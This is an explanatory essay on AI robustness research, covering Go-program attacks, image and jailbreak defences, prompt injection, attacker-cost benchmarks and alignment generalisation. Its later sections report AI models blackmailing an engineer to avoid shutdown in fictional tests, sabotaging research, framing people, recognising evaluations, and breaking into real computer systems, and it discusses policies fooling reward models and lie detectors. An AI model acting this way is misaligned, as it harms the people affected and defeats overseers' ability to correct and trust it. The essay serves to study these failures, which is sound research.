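FAR.AI rated the risk of the main system exploiting its helper as high when the system is trained on a reward model, and lower when it copies human demonstrations, since copying gives it little incentive to fool anyone. It also gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would make AI systems robust before "transformative" AI arrives, a 45 percent chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. "Robust" here meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to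 cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about plans that would still work with vulnerable helpers than about better defences, because few researchers had worked on such plans, while extensive work on defences had brought only modest progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, disagreed with the argument about reward models because, in practice, developers keep collecting human judgements while the policy trains. If the policy produces gibberish that scores highly, people mark it down and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model therefore only has to be right, on average, about what the current policy produces, rather than about every possible text. On this view, a weak reward model is a problem of sample efficiency, since developers need more human judgements to train it, and larger models seem to need fewer. Greenblatt also thought that a policy that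 exploited its reward model would mostly be less useful, which companies have strong commercial reasons to fix.

A FAR.AI researcher accepted much of this but thought the number of judgements might become unmanageable. A modest number would be enough if the reward model generalised from every correction, but it would save hardly any work if people had to correct most exploits one by one. Adversarial training hadn't produced robust models in other settings, and the researcher saw no obvious reason why it would do so here as a by-product. The researcher was most concerned about systems that learn to outperform people, which might need far more training than people could keep up with. Bad behaviour that was rewarded in the meantime might be hard to remove later.

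Greenblatt's reply works well where people can recognise a bad answer and an occasional mistake does little harm, but it is weaker where people can't judge the result. FAR.AI mentioned a system that learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't, and more human judgements of the same kind would only have reinforced this behaviour. The reply also doesn't cover catastrophes, because correction would come too late. Greenblatt acknowledged this and agreed that adversarial training to prevent high-stakes failures was worth having. Greenblatt also pointed out that fragility has an advantage, because people might trick a deceptive AI into revealing what it has done.

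### Beating superhuman Go programs

FAR.AI's argument would matter less if robustness came automatically with greater ability. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attackers trained an adversary through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in a given position, but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

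The adversary wins without playing especially good Go. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time and loses all of it. This "cyclic" attack won 97 percent of games against the 2022 version of the program. A Go expert on the team learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. Every move is legal and the whole board is visible to both sides, so there is no original input from which a norm could measure a change.

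Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go programs to be easy to defend. The programs play far better than people, the attacker has few possible moves each turn, and the attack is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Playing well and resisting attack also shouldn't conflict, since both mean winning games. They replaced epsilon with two more practical standards. The program shouldn't make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation.

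They examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made cyclic positions to the program's training, starting with 0.08 percent of its practice games. The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other, with 18 percent of KataGo's games played against the latest adversary. They also built a new program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's original design caused the weakness.

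In the results below, a "visit" is one step of KataGo's search through possible continuations before a move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo's defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97 |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
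| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |

The defended programs held up against the attacks they had trained on. KataGo trained on the hand-made positions never lost to the original adversary, and in the nine rounds each new version soon beat the previous adversary more than 95 percent of the time. But a slightly different ring defeated KataGo again. The separately trained adversary took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program. The gift attack, which was entirely new, gets KataGo to give away two stones, after which a rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from taking back what it needs. The program with the vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so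 the original network design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the programs learn too narrowly because they play only against copies of themselves.

These results support Ray's worry about errors that remain after training, in a setting with no norm bound. They also show some progress, since attackers won less often when the defended programs searched for longer, and quadrupling the search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the computation an attack needed. But KataGo's failures are benign in Christiano's sense, because the program still plays to win but misjudges a position. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that a capable helper can be easy to exploit, but they provide no evidence about systems with the wrong goal.

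### Vision as a small version of alignment

In 2024 the machine learning researcher Stanislav Fort argued for returning to the study of altered pictures. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so engineers teach a network with labelled examples. The network then agrees with people on almost every ordinary picture. Fort sees alignment as the same kind of task, with human values in place of human vision. In both cases the trained system can match people on average and still differ from them on a huge number of inputs, which random testing will almost never find but an active search finds easily.

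Fort argued that researchers should solve vision first because it is a more limited problem than alignment and already has good benchmarks, and that they would have to solve it on the way to alignment anyway. Fort considered ordinary adversarial training a dead end because it removes errors one at a time and there are far too many of them. The alternative, a defence inspired by biology, combines a network's predictions for a picture at several resolutions. Fort reported that it matched or exceeded the best robustness scores with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

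Later that year, a group including Carlini and Florian Tramèr found that the defence's randomness and the way it combined judgements had masked the gradient. Attacks adapted to the defence removed most of its measured robustness. Athalye's group had found the same fault in seven defences in 2018, and checking for it had been standard advice since then.

Fort's comparison doesn't depend on that particular defence, but two problems can have the same form without having the same solution. A method that makes networks recognise tortoises the way people do might not help an agent that recognises the coin and still runs past it. The claim that alignment has to wait until robustness in vision is solved is also doubtful if Greenblatt is right that training can tolerate fragile reward models, or if FAR.AI's plans for working with vulnerable helpers succeed. The comparison is more convincing as a warning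 that average-case performance is still a poor guide to the worst case, even after more than ten years of work on a problem with free labels and a clear score.

The vision problem is still unsolved in 2026, and the best CIFAR-10 defence fails on about a quarter of the altered pictures. Fort also wrote that larger models had matched people at handling unfamiliar images. That claim is hard to accept without qualification because results on ImageNet's mislabelled pictures were poor, although those pictures misled people too.

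Christiano's concern with rare disasters now appears in research on safe exploration, where Tetteh and Fleming judge agents by their worst episodes as well as their average. FAR.AI has turned to language models, and in 2026 it reported that the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, were brittle under attack. It also studied how well lie detectors work as overseers when developers train models on human preferences. The 2023 argument applies to this different helper too, because a model rewarded for passing a lie detector can pass by being honest or by learning to fool it.

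## How the two kinds of robustness apply to language models

Developers train chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help making explosives, and to behave well in situations that nobody has described to them. Both robustness problems affect this training. A user may attack the model to get an answer that its developer wanted it to withhold, which researchers call a jailbreak. An outsider may also hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else, which is called a prompt injection. Distribution shift needs no attacker, since a model that learned good behaviour in conversations may behave differently once it can send email and run programs.

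### No epsilon for text

An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog gains nothing from the answer "dog", so image attacks had to start from a given picture and stay close to it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper whose 2026 version has the subtitle *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that a jailbreak has no such starting point. The developer wants the model never to explain how to make explosives, whatever the user has written. If $M(p)$ is the model's answer to a prompt $p$, and $H$ is 1 when that answer is harmful, the attacker needs any $p$ at all with

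$$H(M(p))=1$$

This condition contains no original input and no epsilon. It has the same form as Christiano's condition for a catastrophe, so attacks on language models are closer to the problem he described in 2016 than to the norm-bounded problem.

Researchers could still restrict attackers to small edits, but it's hard to say what "small" should mean. Adding the word "not" changes very little text and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reject both norms and edit distance, which counts changes to the text, for this reason. (An LLM is a large language model.)

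Label propagation fails too, because an answer has no correct label to copy from a neighbouring input. Each answer has to be checked for harmful content. Early studies searched answers for stock refusal phrases, while most studies now use a second language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. People don't always do better, since non-experts may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

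The same prompt can also produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, because the model usually samples its words partly at random. A user who gets a refusal can try again. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a test has to measure usefulness as well. For an image classifier, clean accuracy measures this in one number, but nobody has an equivalent for a system that people use for everything from recipes to tax advice.

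Prompt injections are easier to score, because an agent either sent the forbidden email or didn't. But the test needs a realistic environment with working email and files, and these take a lot of work to build.

### Searches that fail for unclear reasons

Projected gradient descent can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect, but text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A search through text therefore has no reliable slope to follow, which is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens, far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ versions of one CIFAR-10 photograph within the usual bound. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known gradient-based attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries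 each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. The attack also needs a number to increase. Since nobody can write harm as a formula, researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that the model agrees to help.

Attacks on text have no distance limit, which removes a useful check on the tests. An attack on an image classifier must always succeed when epsilon is unlimited, so one that doesn't is faulty. But Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks on text often succeed far less than 100 percent of the time, even against undefended models. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the search is poor. Certificates can't show which is true, because a certified radius needs a distance. Many of the most important models are also closed, and their owners change them without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

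Nasr and colleagues showed that a weak search for attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero, and adapted an attack to each. Most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Two of the defences were meant to keep a model following its user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The team also held a contest in which over 500 participants together found successful attacks for every scenario.

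Athalye's group found the same overconfidence in image defences in 2018, but Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade ago. A program using little computing power could attack image models better than any person could, but skilled people had usually done better than programs at attacking language models. A thorough test of a language model defence therefore had to include skilled people, which made it slow and hard to repeat.

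### Whether to simplify again

The papers by Schwinn's and Rando's groups, both from February 2025, make a similar diagnosis. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. They consider the reply that research has become messy because it finally deals with real security. Researchers could have invented a toy problem for text, such as one that allows only additions of a fixed length, but most chose to study attackers without such limits. Rando and colleagues also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they see this as progress on average performance, with hardly any on the worst case.

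Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the problem into measurable parts. One part would cover a single, simple kind of harm, such as the use of slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. Another would use a model trained to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. They also want researchers to use open models and shared leaderboards, and to focus less on breaking the newest commercial system.

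The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. When research is meant to protect real systems, Rando and colleagues think attacks on vaguely defined problems can be worth demonstrating if the harm is clear. When research is meant to increase scientific understanding, they too recommend formal sub-problems, with norm-bounded changes as the example to follow. They are more pessimistic about the outcome because norm-bounded robustness is still unsolved, but they add that a field unable to solve carefully defined problems has little hope of solving vague ones.

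These tests may also trade realism for convenience, but they restrict the attacker less than the norm bound did. The norm bound made labels easy to assign by limiting what the attacker could submit, which Gilmer's group found unrealistic. A test for slurs makes labels easy to assign by limiting which harm counts, so the attacker may still write anything. The hidden key also has an advantage that tests of robust accuracy on images never had. Its designers know that a successful input exists, so when an attack fails, they know that the search is at fault.

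However, a developer could pass the slur test with a list of banned words and learn nothing about preventing help with explosives. Schwinn and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They mention image defences that failed when colours or weather changed, and simple rewordings of harmful requests that people found, automated attacks missed, and most leading models failed to block. They answer that simplified work should complement realistic work, and that no single paper should be expected to cover everything. Goodfellow also intended norm balls as a toy game, but most of the field kept working on it. The proposal uses better toy problems but includes nothing to prevent this from happening again.

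*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) responds to the request for reproducible tests without reducing the problem to one easy harm. Earlier versions compared a system's behaviour with and without jailbreaks and sorted attacks by how they work. The new version standardises the whole procedure, from experimental design to the grading of answers, because differences in procedure could otherwise look like differences in robustness.

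### Measuring an attacker's time and money

Models have become much harder to jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against models from before 2025, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. It describes a "qualitative leap" in newer models that reason before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But advanced attacks that span several messages or combine methods still succeeded more than half the time.

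The newest models do better again, although different tests use different requests, attacks and judges, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Simple disguises of a request hardly ever worked. The study's two most informative attacks were an adaptive search, which revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, and a single attempt at persuasion:

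| Attack | Opus 4.8, success (%) | Fable 5, success (%) | Fable 5.1, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Fable 5.1 was easier to break than its predecessor, Fable 5, with both attacks, especially persuasion. Testing with only one kind of attack would have hidden most of this difference, as Kang's group had found for networks trained against different kinds of image change.

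A percentage also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, so some testers now measure the attacker's effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference for certain kinds of malicious request. More capable models weren't reliably safer, as capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2=0.097$). Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

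FAR.AI, the nonprofit that made the argument about vulnerable helper networks, measures an attacker's effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that combines known attack methods and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker would pay to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. The estimated cost of covering all the areas tested was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000.

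The dollar figure replaces epsilon with a limit on the attacker's budget, which is more realistic because real attackers have budgets. The figure still depends on the attacks that the testers tried, and, as with robust accuracy, a better search can only lower it. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the tests.

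The searches are improving too. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers only the filters that guard against biological weapons. But if the result holds more widely, the claim that people are the best attackers of language models is already out of date, and testers could regain some of the speed that image researchers had.

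The move to text has also helped defenders in one way, because a filter can detect instructions for a weapon in a model's answer without information about how the user obtained them. With an image classifier, the label "guacamole" doesn't reveal that the picture showed a cat. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from such filters, and FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Rando and colleagues are more cautious, because a user can divide a harmful request into questions that each look innocent, and outsiders can't easily test a secret combination of filters properly.

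### Trained on chats, used as agents

The idea of distribution shift needs less change to apply to language models. In the notation of *Concrete Problems*, a recent language model's $p_0$ might be conversations, while its $p^*$ includes long tasks with email and other software. The main difference is that a language model has to keep its values and refusals under the shift, whereas the cheque reader had to keep recognising digits. A language model may stay competent and still act badly, as in goal misgeneralisation.

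*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the data used to train these models to be harmless consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models for chat. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

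The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
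| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1 |

In the last row's training data, a user asks for advice and the model only has to give a thoughtful answer. The model has no tools, and its own future isn't at stake. Yet training on this data led to test results as good as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

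The separate audits use automated conversations to look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of the audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on cases like the test, since the developer loses a way of detecting the problem without having solved it. Alex Ray had made much the same complaint about adversarial training.

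Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, did train on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. Recognising the test may also help explain Sonnet 4.5's good score. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that the model scored 0 percent on misalignment tests but had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. An image classifier can't recognise from a photograph that it is being tested. If a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test itself introduces distribution shift, because its situations differ from real use in a way the model can detect.

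The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that a model should learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. The figures are consistent with that, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways.

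### Documents and stories about AI

Another method changes a model's predictions about how an AI will behave, before conversational training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were about the dilemmas in the test. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

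Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a clearer sign that such documents affect how later training generalises. They first trained models on texts about a specification, which describes the behaviour the developer wants, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the texts discussed. Like the tank pictures in MIRI's parable, the examples were consistent with more than one rule, and the texts helped determine which one the models learned.

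OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported a much less encouraging result. It compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, another on 230,000 in which they choose the wrong one, and the third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

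On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained without the documents. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the version trained on bad examples scored higher than the one trained on good examples. When the models worked as agents, average scores didn't differ significantly. The researchers suspect that training on any text about alignment may have helped more than training on text about the right choices.

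It is unclear why the two companies got different results. Anthropic used documents that explained a character and its reasons, and included exercises in harmlessness in later training. OpenAI used documents that described AIs choosing between two actions, and left safety out of later training to isolate the effect of the documents. Either difference could be responsible. But both sets of results show that good scores on tests close to the training material are weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations less like it.

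Opinions of the progress vary within Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues were encouraged, and noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent on their blackmail tests, but cautioned that this did not guarantee safety in other situations. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These views are compatible if broad generalisation is possible but takes unusually good data. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, recommends varying the decisions in the training data and the situations in which they arise. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this when they added descriptions of tools to harmful chat requests. Behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were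 no use for the task.

Failures have also occurred outside fictional tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security evaluations, after a configuration error gave them access to the internet. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents, so unfamiliar conditions can't be the whole explanation.

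Attack and shift can also occur together. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) applied the same three jailbreak attacks to seven models while varying the models' operating state. An attack's success rate rose or fell substantially when the state changed. Most tests use only a plain default state, so their scores may poorly predict how well a model will resist the same attack in use.
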